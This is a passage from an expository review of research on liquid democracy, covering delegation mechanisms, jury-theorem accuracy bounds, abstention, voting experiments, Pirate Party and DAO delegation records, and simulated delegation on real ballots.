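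Chatterjee and colleagues describe safe delegation as preserving enough variance in the outcome. The phrase is confusing, because the variance of the vote total rises enormously in the star network. A safe mechanism instead preserves a large number of separate judgements.

They give two conditions that each limit the damage. The first is that no voter holds a large weight, which keeps the total close to its expected value, as in the earlier bound for weighted votes. The second is that few voters delegate. Among a million voters with competences near one half, chance typically moves the number of correct votes by about 500. A hundred delegations can change that number by at most 100, so they can lower accuracy by at most about 0.08, and ten can lower it by at most 0.008. These bounds hold even if every delegated vote is wrong. In general, with $n$ voters, a mechanism that moves fewer than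 $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ votes does no harm in the limit if competences stay between β and 1 − β.

In networks where everyone knows everyone, the weights are harder to control directly, so Chatterjee and colleagues sort voters into bands of competence of width α, within which nobody approves anyone else. If α is 0.1, there are at most ten bands. Voters in each band below the top copy randomly chosen voters they approve of in higher bands. The top band votes independently, so its share of correct votes is close to its expected value. The next band can then do only slightly worse than expected, and so on down. If voters delegate only when they approve of at least $j$ people, each band adds a shortfall of order $n/j^{1/3}$. Because the number of bands is limited, the total shortfall is small when $j$ is large.

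The same argument shows when delegation is useful. Chatterjee and colleagues define *strong positive gain* as a gain of at least some fixed amount in every large electorate of a given kind where enough people delegate, not just in one favourable electorate of each size. Suppose that everyone knows everyone, α is 0.1 and average competence is between 0.45 and 0.5. If 55 per cent of voters delegate, they raise the average by at least 0.055, to above one half, and a large group is then almost certain to be right. With an odd number of voters, direct voting would be right at most about 61 per cent of the time, by Owen and colleagues' limit for an average of one half. The gain is therefore at least about 0.39.

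In this example, slightly more than half of the voters need to delegate. The printed theorem allows slightly less than half, which might leave the average just short of one half. For networks where voters have few acquaintances, the printed theorem guarantees a fixed gain from any number of delegations. This cannot hold for numbers far below $\sqrt n$, because their effect is negligible compared with the chance variation of a direct vote.

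No one knows how well real networks fit these conditions. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that delegation works best where people know roughly similar numbers of others, and they suggest testing this on social networks and on models of networks with a few very well-connected members. They also assume that nobody delegates to a less competent person. This rules out delegation loops, so they can allow mutual acquaintance, which caused trouble in the extension of Halpern and colleagues' model. Because of this assumption, their work does not show that delegation in mutual networks is safe when voters misjudge each other.

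### Two factions

In a later paper, *Liquid Democracy With Two Opposing Factions*, the same five people (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) no longer assume that either option is correct. They divide the voters into two factions, one supporting each option. The members of each faction choose their delegations together to maximize their side's chance of winning.

Delegation could matter even to people who already agree, because concentrating votes helps the side that expects to lose, as in Caragiannis and Micha's star. Suppose that 40 supporters of a proposal each turn up with probability 0.7, against 30 opponents who are certain to vote. The supporters can expect 28 votes and win with probability of only about 0.20. If they all delegate to one member, they win whenever that member turns up, which has probability 0.7. Against 20 opponents, delegating this way would lower their probability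 of winning from about 0.99 to 0.7.

Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm that finds approximately the best delegations using little communication and incomplete information about the other faction. They also characterise the best strategies when a faction knows everything about the other. Finding the best strategy in general is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though solving it may take too long to be practical.

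### A report that arrives after people have delegated

Gilbert and colleagues kept the assumption that there is a correct answer but dropped the assumption that voters' errors are independent. In their model, people first delegate, then a public signal arrives, such as a security audit, a news report or a piece of misinformation, and then the casting voters vote. The signal has two possible values, and each voter has a separate competence for each. Errors are independent once the signal is known, but not before.

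One of their motivating cases is a decentralised autonomous organisation, an online body whose members vote on matters such as changes to its software. Such an organisation might let members delegate their votes before the audit of a proposed change is published.

In their first example, the signal is equally likely to take either value, which one can think of as an accurate report and a misleading one. One voter relies heavily on reports and has competence 1 if the report is accurate and 0.4 if it is misleading. Everyone else ignores reports and has competence 0.6 in both cases. The report reader's average is 0.7, so a rule of delegating to anyone with a better average gives that person every vote. The group is then right with probability

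$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0.4=0.7.$$

Under direct voting, the expected number of correct votes is well above half whether or not the report is misleading, so the probability of a correct decision tends to 1. The loss tends to 0.3 on average, and to 0.6 when the report is misleading.

Gilbert and colleagues call this a fallacy of averaging, but the average loss has a simpler cause, which is that one person is given every vote, as in the case of one expert among many. An expert whose competence was always 0.7 would produce the same average accuracy, with or without delegation.

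A small change to the example isolates the harm done by averaging. Suppose half of the electorate are report readers, with competence 1 when the report is accurate and 0.45 when it is misleading, and each of the others delegates to a different reader. Nobody carries more than two votes, and every delegation moves a vote from someone with average competence 0.6 to someone with 0.725. But when the report is misleading, all the casting voters have competence 0.45, and a large group of them is almost certain to be wrong. Under direct voting, average competence in that case would be 0.525, and a large group would almost certainly be right. As the electorate grows, the probability of a correct decision therefore approaches one half with delegation, compared with 1 under direct voting.

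In Gilbert and colleagues' second example, delegating to people with lower average competence helps. Half of the voters, group A, have competence 0.6 whether the report is accurate or misleading. The other half, group B, have competence 1 if it is accurate and 0.3 if it is misleading, so their average is 0.65. In the delegation that helps, each member of B delegates to a different member of A. The table gives the probabilities of a correct decision for 200 voters, counting ties as correct.

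| | Report accurate | Report misleading | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average competence, direct voting | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.625 |
| Group accuracy, direct voting | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Average competence, B delegates to A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Group accuracy, B delegates to A | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

As the electorate grows, the overall accuracy of direct voting approaches one half and that of delegated voting approaches 1. When the report is accurate, direct voters have far more competence than a large majority needs. Delegation gives up that excess and raises competence above one half when the report is inaccurate. The votes of any two members of group B have a correlation of about 0.54, so by the variance measure used for correlated votes, the group is equivalent to fewer than two independent voters.

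These losses depend on delegations being fixed before the report comes out. LiquidFeedback's members can recall a delegation at any time, so people who read the report and understood whom it would mislead could correct the problem by recalling theirs. But people who delegate because they do not follow the issue are the least likely to do so.

### Three rules for delegating before the report

Gilbert and colleagues propose three mechanisms that compare voters separately for each kind of report. In all three, a neighbour is *favoured* for a given kind of report if he is better at it than the voter by at least a margin α, and *confounded* if he is worse by more than a tolerance β. Anyone in between is neutral. α and β can differ between kinds of report, but in the examples below α is 0.2 and β is 0.05 for both kinds.

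The **intersection mechanism** lets people delegate only to neighbours who are approved under both reports. Once the report is known, errors are independent and every delegation has gone to a more accurate voter, so results for independent voters can apply to each report separately. The neighbours approved under both reports may be only some of those approved under one, so a result carries over only if it still holds when people choose from any sufficiently large part of their approved neighbours. Chatterjee and colleagues' result for networks with few acquaintances meets this condition because it covers any delegation rule. Their results for choosing at random among *all* approved neighbours need a further check. The mechanism suits questions on which the same people are the best judges under both reports. If the ranking reverses with the report, there may be no delegation at all.

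The **confounded-set mechanism** also accepts a neighbour who is favoured for one report and not confounded for the other. Suppose Ana has competence 0.5 whether the report is accurate or misleading. Ben has 0.75 if it is accurate and 0.46 if it is misleading, and Chloe has the reverse. Neither is better than Ana in both cases, but if she tosses a fair coin to choose between them, her delegate's expected competence is 0.605 in each case. Loops cannot form, because each delegate's two competences add up to at least 0.15 more than the delegator's. In general, this works with a suitably weighted coin if the product of the two αs exceeds the product of the two βs.

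This mechanism raises the expected competence behind each vote for both reports, but it does not necessarily make the group more likely to be right. If thousands of people have delegated to Ana, one toss sends all their votes to Ben or all to Chloe. If the votes go to Ben and the report is misleading, they are cast with a competence of 0.46. Gilbert and colleagues therefore guarantee accuracy only if the final weights are sufficiently spread out and the average competence after all the coin tosses is close to its expected value. They prove a limit on the weights for networks in which only a bounded number of people know each voter, and leave the rest unproven.

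The **certified-path mechanism** uses messages between neighbours to look further ahead. Each possible delegation scores +1 for a report if the neighbour is favoured and −1 if he is neutral, and confounded neighbours are excluded. Voters pass along the total scores of the paths ahead of them and accept only paths whose totals are not negative for either report. For example:

| Voter | Report accurate | Report misleading |
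|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Chloe | 0.93 | 0.70 |

If Ana knows only Ben, she can't delegate under either of the other mechanisms, because Ben is slightly worse than she is when the report is misleading. But Ben can delegate to Chloe, who is favoured for both reports. Ana's delegation to Ben scores +1 and −1, Ben's delegation to Chloe scores +1 and +1, and the totals of 2 and 0 are acceptable. Ana's vote ends with Chloe, who is better than Ana in both cases.

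Gilbert and colleagues prove that this mechanism never creates loops and that every delegated vote ends with someone better by at least α − β for each report. If only a bounded number of people know each voter, the final weights also have a fixed limit. With the margins used here, that limit is 65,535 votes if at most two people know each voter and over 21 million if at most three do. The accuracy guarantee is explicit when the expected number of correct votes exceeds half by much more than $\sqrt n$. For closer votes, Gilbert and colleagues rely on the argument in the 2025 paper.

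None of the three mechanisms would produce the helpful delegations in the example with groups A and B. Every mechanism requires delegation to bring some improvement for both reports, but members of B are always right when the report is accurate, so nobody can do better than they do in that case. Group A would not delegate either, so accuracy would stay at the level of direct voting. A voter would need more than local information to see that B should delegate, because they would have to know that the whole electorate has more competence than it needs in one case and too little in the other.

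All three also require voters to know how their neighbours would compare under a report that does not exist yet. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that reputation or certification systems could supply these comparisons, but leave open how to learn them and how voters might respond strategically. The conditions are harder to meet with more than two possible reports, and for the margins used here, the confounded-set guarantee covers at most four possible reports.

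### Abstaining instead of delegating

People who doubt their own judgement can also abstain. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a jury theorem for voters who first learn about their competence, which is fixed but unknown to them, by practising on similar questions with known answers. They vote on the real question only if their estimated probability of having competence above one half exceeds a threshold. In Karge's simulations, half of the voters have competence 0.75 and half 0.35, and they practise on 19 questions. With no initial opinion about themselves and a threshold of one half, they vote if they got at least ten right, which about 99 per cent of the stronger voters and 9 per cent of the weaker ones do. This raises average competence among those voting from 0.55 to about 0.72 and, for a group of 50, the probability of a correct majority from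 about 0.73 to about 0.99. Karge's general lower bound on that probability is only 0.17 in this case.

Karge also states a theorem that accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows, if average competence *before* anyone abstains is above one half by a fixed margin. This holds if everyone starts with the same opinion of their own competence and uses the same threshold, because more competent people then vote more often. The theorem as stated also allows different initial opinions, and then it can fail. If the weaker half are so overconfident that they always vote, and the stronger half so doubtful that they vote one time in nine, the conditions can hold while the group is almost always wrong. The accuracy of a direct vote would also tend to 1 under the same competence condition, so where the theorem holds, it shows that abstention is safe in large groups, while the benefit of abstention appears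 in smaller ones.

Karge suggests applying the theorem to large language models, which sometimes hallucinate, giving false answers with confidence. Several models, or several lines of reasoning from one model, would use feedback to estimate their own reliability and abstain when their confidence is low. Karge leaves testing this to future work. The method would have to handle shared errors, because the theorem assumes that voters err independently. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models predicting share prices had an error correlation of 0.96, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 64.9 per cent expected if their errors were independent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 AI models to calibrate a statistical model of dependence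 in which some error remains however large the committee is. Selecting more competent voters may not help much with shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of panels of models that grade other models' answers, neither weighting votes by accuracy nor a standard statistical alternative closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the panels and independent judges.

Delegating passes a vote to someone else, while abstaining removes it from the count. If Ana, Ben and Eve abstain in the sailing club, Chloe and Dev have one vote each and the result is a tie. If they delegate as before, Chloe wins by three to two. By delegating, members can give Chloe more weight if they think she knows more than Dev, whereas if they abstain, everyone who still votes has equal weight.

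Whether unreliable voters should delegate or abstain depends on what they know. Voters who know only that they are unreliable should usually abstain. In the earlier model of confidence-based delegation, they gave their votes to random people, which makes the weights unequal without raising expected average competence above what abstaining would produce. Voters who can recognise an expert may do better to delegate. In the group of 101 with one expert of competence 0.9, four delegations to the expert raised accuracy from 0.982 to 0.987, while accuracy falls to 0.980 if the same four people abstain.

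Karge argues that abstention avoids the concentration of voting weight that makes local delegation unsafe. When people abstain instead of delegating, no one casts more than one vote, but a few people still decide if almost everyone abstains. Chatterjee and colleagues also consider abstention but allow it only for people who could have delegated, because otherwise everyone except one voter might abstain.

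## What people do when they can delegate: experiments and records of use

The guarantees for random delegation hold only if delegation raises the average competence behind the votes and leaves nobody with a large share of them. Researchers have looked for these patterns in experiments and in the records of organisations that use delegated voting. The experiments used questions with known answers, so they can measure accuracy. A party's votes on its own programme have no known right answers, so its records can show who took part, who delegated to whom and how much weight people carried, but not whether the decisions were right.

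### Groups whose members know one another

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* includes six experiments from 2022, with 168 participants in groups of 14 to 50 whose members already had social ties. Each task consisted of eight questions on one topic, such as naming the country of a landmark or predicting football results. Participants saw only the topic before choosing whether to answer the questions themselves or let someone else in the group answer for them. That person could delegate too. At the end, everyone answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare delegated and direct voting by the same people on the same questions.

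Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases, or 46 per cent. The rate ranged from 22 to 80 per cent across tasks. Less competent people delegated more often. On the researchers' fitted curve, the delegation rate falls from about 60 per cent at a competence of 0.43 to about 36 per cent at 0.88.

People also tended to choose more competent delegates, but the tendency was weak. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by competence and measured how attractive each group was to delegators. The rank correlation between competence and attractiveness was 0.17, where 1 would mean that the more competent group always attracted more delegations. Among delegators in the two middle groups, which contained two thirds of the participants, the association was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. However, eight questions give only a rough estimate of someone's competence, so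 the true association may be stronger.

Revel and three colleagues published a conference paper on the subject, *Liquid Democracy in Practice*, in 2022. Revel's doctoral thesis, *Diversity and Expertise in Representative Governance* (2023), gives a longer account of the six experiments and adds that those who delegated were less competent on average than those who received delegations.

The experiment's design may exaggerate that difference, because participants answered the delegated questions last and got no reward for correct answers. If they were tired or bored by then, they would have seemed less competent on those topics than they were, and the direct vote would have seemed less accurate. The researchers chose this order so that participants would not guess the purpose of the experiment while deciding whether to delegate.

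Most delegates carried little weight. Of those who voted directly, 15 per cent received one delegation, 6 per cent received two and about 5 per cent received five or more. Only four loops occurred in all the experiments, each between two people. In one experiment, more than half of the votes went to a single participant, but the researchers found this kind of concentration in only one of the 32 cases they checked. They also noticed that the number of people who together controlled half the votes was roughly the square root of the group's size, which would be seven people in a group of 49. If this pattern continued in larger groups, nobody would need to hold a large share of the votes, but groups of 14 to 50 are too small to establish how weights grow.

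*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* concludes that delegated voting was more likely overall to find the truth than direct voting, and puts the comparison itself in an online appendix. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) write in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* that the difference was not statistically significant and that there were few data points.

A large gain would have been surprising. The competence estimates average about 0.67, and a majority of 25 independent voters with that competence is right about 96 per cent of the time. Delegation could therefore help mainly with questions that most of the group got wrong.

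### Strangers and labelled experts

Mooers and colleagues ran two experiments and got results less favourable to delegation. They reported them in *Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (2022, revised 2026).

In one experiment, 300 participants, mostly undergraduates, met over Zoom and voted on which of two boxes contained a prize. Each participant received a hint and knew how likely it was to be correct. A fifth of each group were experts, whose hints were right with probability 0.7. For everyone else, the probability was between 0.5 and 0.7. In some rounds, non-experts could vote or delegate, and the computer assigned each delegated vote to a randomly chosen expert. In other rounds, they could abstain but not delegate. Everyone earned money if the group decided correctly.

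In theory, delegation can improve slightly on having everyone vote here, but only if people use it sparingly. The next table shows the accuracy of a group of five with one expert if only the non-experts with the weakest hints delegate.

| Share of non-experts who delegate | Probability of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.717 |
| 22% (the best equilibrium) | 0.731 |
| 50% | 0.718 |
| 75% | 0.704 |
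| All | 0.700 |

When 50 per cent of non-experts delegate, nearly all of the possible gain disappears, because the expert usually holds at least three of the five votes. In groups of 15 with three experts, only 16 per cent of non-experts delegate in the best equilibrium.

Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as in the best equilibrium. When they could abstain instead, they abstained about as often as theory recommends, around 40 per cent of the time. The difference was greatest among people whose hints were almost as good as the expert's. In groups of five, non-experts with a hint of 0.65 or better delegated 37 per cent of the time but abstained only 9 per cent.

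In the other experiment, Mooers and colleagues gave no probabilities, because exact ones might encourage people to compare their own number with the expert's and forget about the rest of the group. They recruited 550 people online and showed each 300 moving dots for one second. Most dots moved at random, but 3 or 5 per cent moved together to the left or right, and participants had to say which. In some groups, participants then chose whether to cast that answer as a vote or delegate. In others, they chose whether to vote or abstain. Groups had 5, 15 or 125 members, and the experts were the 20 per cent of each group with the best recent scores.

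Delegation was again much more common than abstention, and more than twice as common in groups of five. Participants overestimated the experts' accuracy. When 5 per cent of the dots moved together, they believed experts were right 71 per cent of the time, but the true figure was 63 per cent. On average, their estimates of their own accuracy were close to the truth.

### How large the loss was

In the box experiment, delegated and universal voting gave the same result more than 70 per cent of the time, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Mooers and colleagues then used bootstrapping, repeating the experiment 100,000 times on a computer with participants drawn at random from the real ones. They looked only at decisions on which the two rules disagreed. The table gives the share of repeats in which universal voting was right more often than the alternative.

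| Experiment | Against delegation | Against abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, groups of 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Boxes, groups of 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Dots, groups of 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Dots, groups of 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Dots, group of 125 | 95% | 48% |

Universal voting beats delegation in every row, but 67 or 70 per cent is weak evidence when 50 per cent would mean no difference. Only the two larger sizes in the dots experiment reach the 95 per cent that researchers usually require. The paper concludes that universal voting did best in both experiments, although abstention did slightly better in the box experiment.

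The paper's introduction also makes the loss sound larger than it was. According to the introduction, when the two rules disagreed about the boxes, universal voting was right more than two thirds of the time. In the results section, that figure is the share of repeats in which universal voting was right more often than delegation. In a typical repeat with groups of five, universal voting was right in about 54 per cent of the disagreements and delegation in 46 per cent. The rules disagreed about a quarter of the time, so delegation lowered the group's accuracy by about two percentage points. That is still more than the 1.4 points delegation could have added in the best equilibrium.

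Mooers and colleagues suggest two mistakes that could explain the excessive delegation. People may underestimate how much information a group loses when many votes depend on one person's judgement. They may also think only about themselves and the expert, and ignore what other voters will do. Someone who considers abstaining has to ask who will vote instead, and so thinks about the rest of the group.

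The participants did not learn much from experience either. After each round of the box experiment, except those in which the computer required everyone to vote, they found out how many people had delegated. This information had almost no effect on how often they delegated in the next round.

### Why the experiments differ

The results conflict less than the researchers' conclusions do. Neither group found a significant difference in accuracy in the raw data, and people delegated often in both sets of experiments. The 46 per cent delegation rate among acquaintances is more than twice the best rate for either group size in the box experiment.

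Revel's explanation is that acquaintances can find experts through what they know about one another, while the strangers in the other experiments could not. That difference matters for testing whether voters recognise competence, but it does not explain why delegation did worse among the strangers. In their experiments, the computer sent every delegated vote to an actual expert, or at least to someone who had recently been more accurate, so delegation should have worked better than it did among acquaintances, who had to choose their own delegates.

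A more likely explanation is how much better the experts were than the other voters. In the easier version of the dots task, the formula for optimal weights gives an expert with competence 0.63 only about 1.6 times the weight of a voter with 0.58. In the box experiment, it gives the expert about twice the weight of an average non-expert. Competence varied more among the acquaintances, and the formula gives a participant from their top group, with competence 0.88, nearly five times the weight of one with 0.60. The same number of delegations can therefore be far too many in one experiment and reasonable in another.

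The kind of question may also matter. The hints about the boxes were independent by design, and universal voting works best under that condition. People who answer general knowledge questions often share the same misconceptions, so a few well-informed delegates could correct a mistaken majority. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time, for example by giving the same group of friends easy and misleading questions, or by paying only some of them for correct answers.

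### The professor and the Pirate Party

The best-known delegate in the German Pirate Party was a linguistics professor in Bamberg. So many members gave him their votes in LiquidFeedback that his "vote was like a decree", according to *Der Spiegel* (quoted in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*). In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) studied how much power such delegates had across the party and how they used it.

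Daily copies of the party's database from August 2010 to November 2013 covered 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and about 499,000 votes on 6,517 proposals. Most voters had no delegations, and only 38 ever had more than 100. Delegations became more unequally distributed over time, and pairs of people who delegated to each other on different subjects became less common. After a party congress in 2011, members argued about whether voters with so much weight were compatible with democracy, and many users became inactive.

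In the records, members had voted the same way as their future delegates on 61 per cent of the proposals on which both had voted, compared with 51 per cent for two members picked at random. Shared opinions therefore had a modest influence on whom people chose as delegates. This is relevant to Caragiannis and Micha's objection that people delegate to those who share their views, but it cannot settle it, because political agreement is different from confidence in the same factual answer.

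If one removes all the delegated votes, 84.9 per cent of the results stay the same, so delegation changed about one result in seven. This comparison leaves out everyone who delegated instead of voting. Direct voting in the sense of the jury theorem would include them, but nobody knows how they would have voted.

Kling and colleagues distinguish a voter's potential power from the power the voter exercises. Suppose a proposal needs two thirds of the votes and, without one delegate's 50 votes, would fail with 60 for and 40 against. The delegate has potential power because voting yes would bring support to 110 out of 150, enough to pass. The delegate exercises that power only by voting yes, since a no vote leaves the result unchanged.

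On average, powerful voters reversed the result in only about a third of the votes where they could have, and the share was lower for those with more power. Kling and colleagues conclude that these voters used their power wisely, and suggest that public voting and the risk of losing delegations made them careful.

Delegates need not have held back to produce these figures, however. A delegate who agrees with the other voters two times in three will also reverse the result in about a third of such cases, and one who votes by tossing a coin will do so in half. Delegates may also have agreed with the majority because other members copied them, which was possible since the votes were public. And when a delegate did reverse a result, we cannot tell from the records whether the new decision was better. Gölz and colleagues add that even if powerful voters behave responsibly, there are still reasons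 to want power distributed more evenly.

The averages also leave open how often the professor decided a vote alone.

### Blockchain organisations

Delegated voting is now common in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, some of which control billions of dollars. Members usually get votes in proportion to the digital tokens they own, so weights can be very unequal before anyone delegates. DAOs are therefore a poor test of a model in which everyone starts with one vote, but they provide useful evidence about how delegates behave when money is at stake.

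Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied 18 of these organisations in 2024. Delegates voted on only about a third of proposals on average, according to Li and Pournaras's *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026). Without a rule for replacing absent delegates, a vote given to a typical delegate would go unused most of the time. The average does not show whether the delegates with the most votes, whose absences would affect the results more, were absent as often as those with few.

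Hall summarised the study in *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, published by a16z crypto, an investment firm with a stake in the industry. He concluded that liquid democracy has potential but needs the right infrastructure, incentives and culture.

Li and Pournaras also cite research showing that a small number of delegates control most of the voting power in DAOs, and report that in one DAO, Arbitrum, people can openly buy delegated votes on individual proposals. This evidence is about participation and voting weight. Measuring accuracy would require proposals whose success everyone had agreed to judge by a later result, such as a fund's returns.

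### Simulated delegation on real ballots

In a paper released in July 2026 and revised in November, Li and Pournaras simulated how delegation would have affected ballots from real votes. They used 20 local elections on how to spend public money, a similar vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, and a survey in which 60,000 US adults gave their views on 34 policies.

For Aarau, they had ballots and survey answers from 222 voters. They assumed that the half with the least expertise stayed at home, then let these people delegate to members of the most expert tenth who resembled them in age, district and politics. Accuracy here means agreement with the result if everyone had voted. Direct voting by everyone therefore scores 100 per cent, and delegation cannot beat it. The study can show only whether delegation offsets the accuracy lost to low turnout.

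It usually did not when delegates voted according to their own preferences. The table shows how agreement with the full vote changed compared with letting the less expert half abstain. In the last column, each delegate casts a ballot that combines the preferences of everyone they represent. The local votes use a counting rule designed to give groups of voters a proportional share of the budget.

| Data | Delegates vote their own preferences | Delegates cast a combined ballot |
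|---|---|---|
| Aarau | −3% | +7% |
| 20 local elections, median | 0% | −5% |
| US survey | −3% | 0% |

In Aarau, a free clothes exchange and a boule project lost funding when the less expert voters, who liked both projects more than the others did, abstained. Having these voters delegate to experts rarely restored the funding, because the experts were older and gave the projects few points. When each delegate cast the average ballot of the people they represented, both projects won funding every time. In the 20 elections, a delegate's combined ballot backed only projects that at least half of their followers had approved. Few projects met that threshold, so the combined ballots left out much of the followers' support.

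Delegation helped when people who didn't vote themselves wanted different things from those who did and their delegates passed those wishes on, but it did harm when delegates followed their own wishes instead. The result also depended on the rule for counting votes. In Aarau, both kinds of delegation did worse than abstention under a rule that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.

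These findings are about how well delegation represents preferences. In the US survey, the researchers measured expertise with factual questions, such as which party controlled the Senate. Delegation to better-informed people moved one more of the 34 majorities away from the full vote. If that policy question had a correct answer, the change could have been an improvement, but it counts as an error under this measure.

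The simulations also show what happens when popular delegates fail to vote. In the 20 elections, each voter without a direct vote first named a single delegate. When the most popular 30 per cent of delegates dropped out, 26 per cent of all votes went uncounted. If voters also supplied backup delegates and a ballot of their own for emergencies, the loss fell to 3 per cent. Only the absent delegates' own votes were then missing, and delegates made up a tenth of the electorate.

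Without backups, more votes were lost when people could see who was already popular. With strong herding, the share of uncounted votes rose to 49 per cent in some of the elections. Li and Pournaras therefore propose encrypting delegations until voting closes. How much this would help depends on how strongly people follow the crowd when choosing a delegate. Nobody has measured this, so they used a range of values from other online networks.
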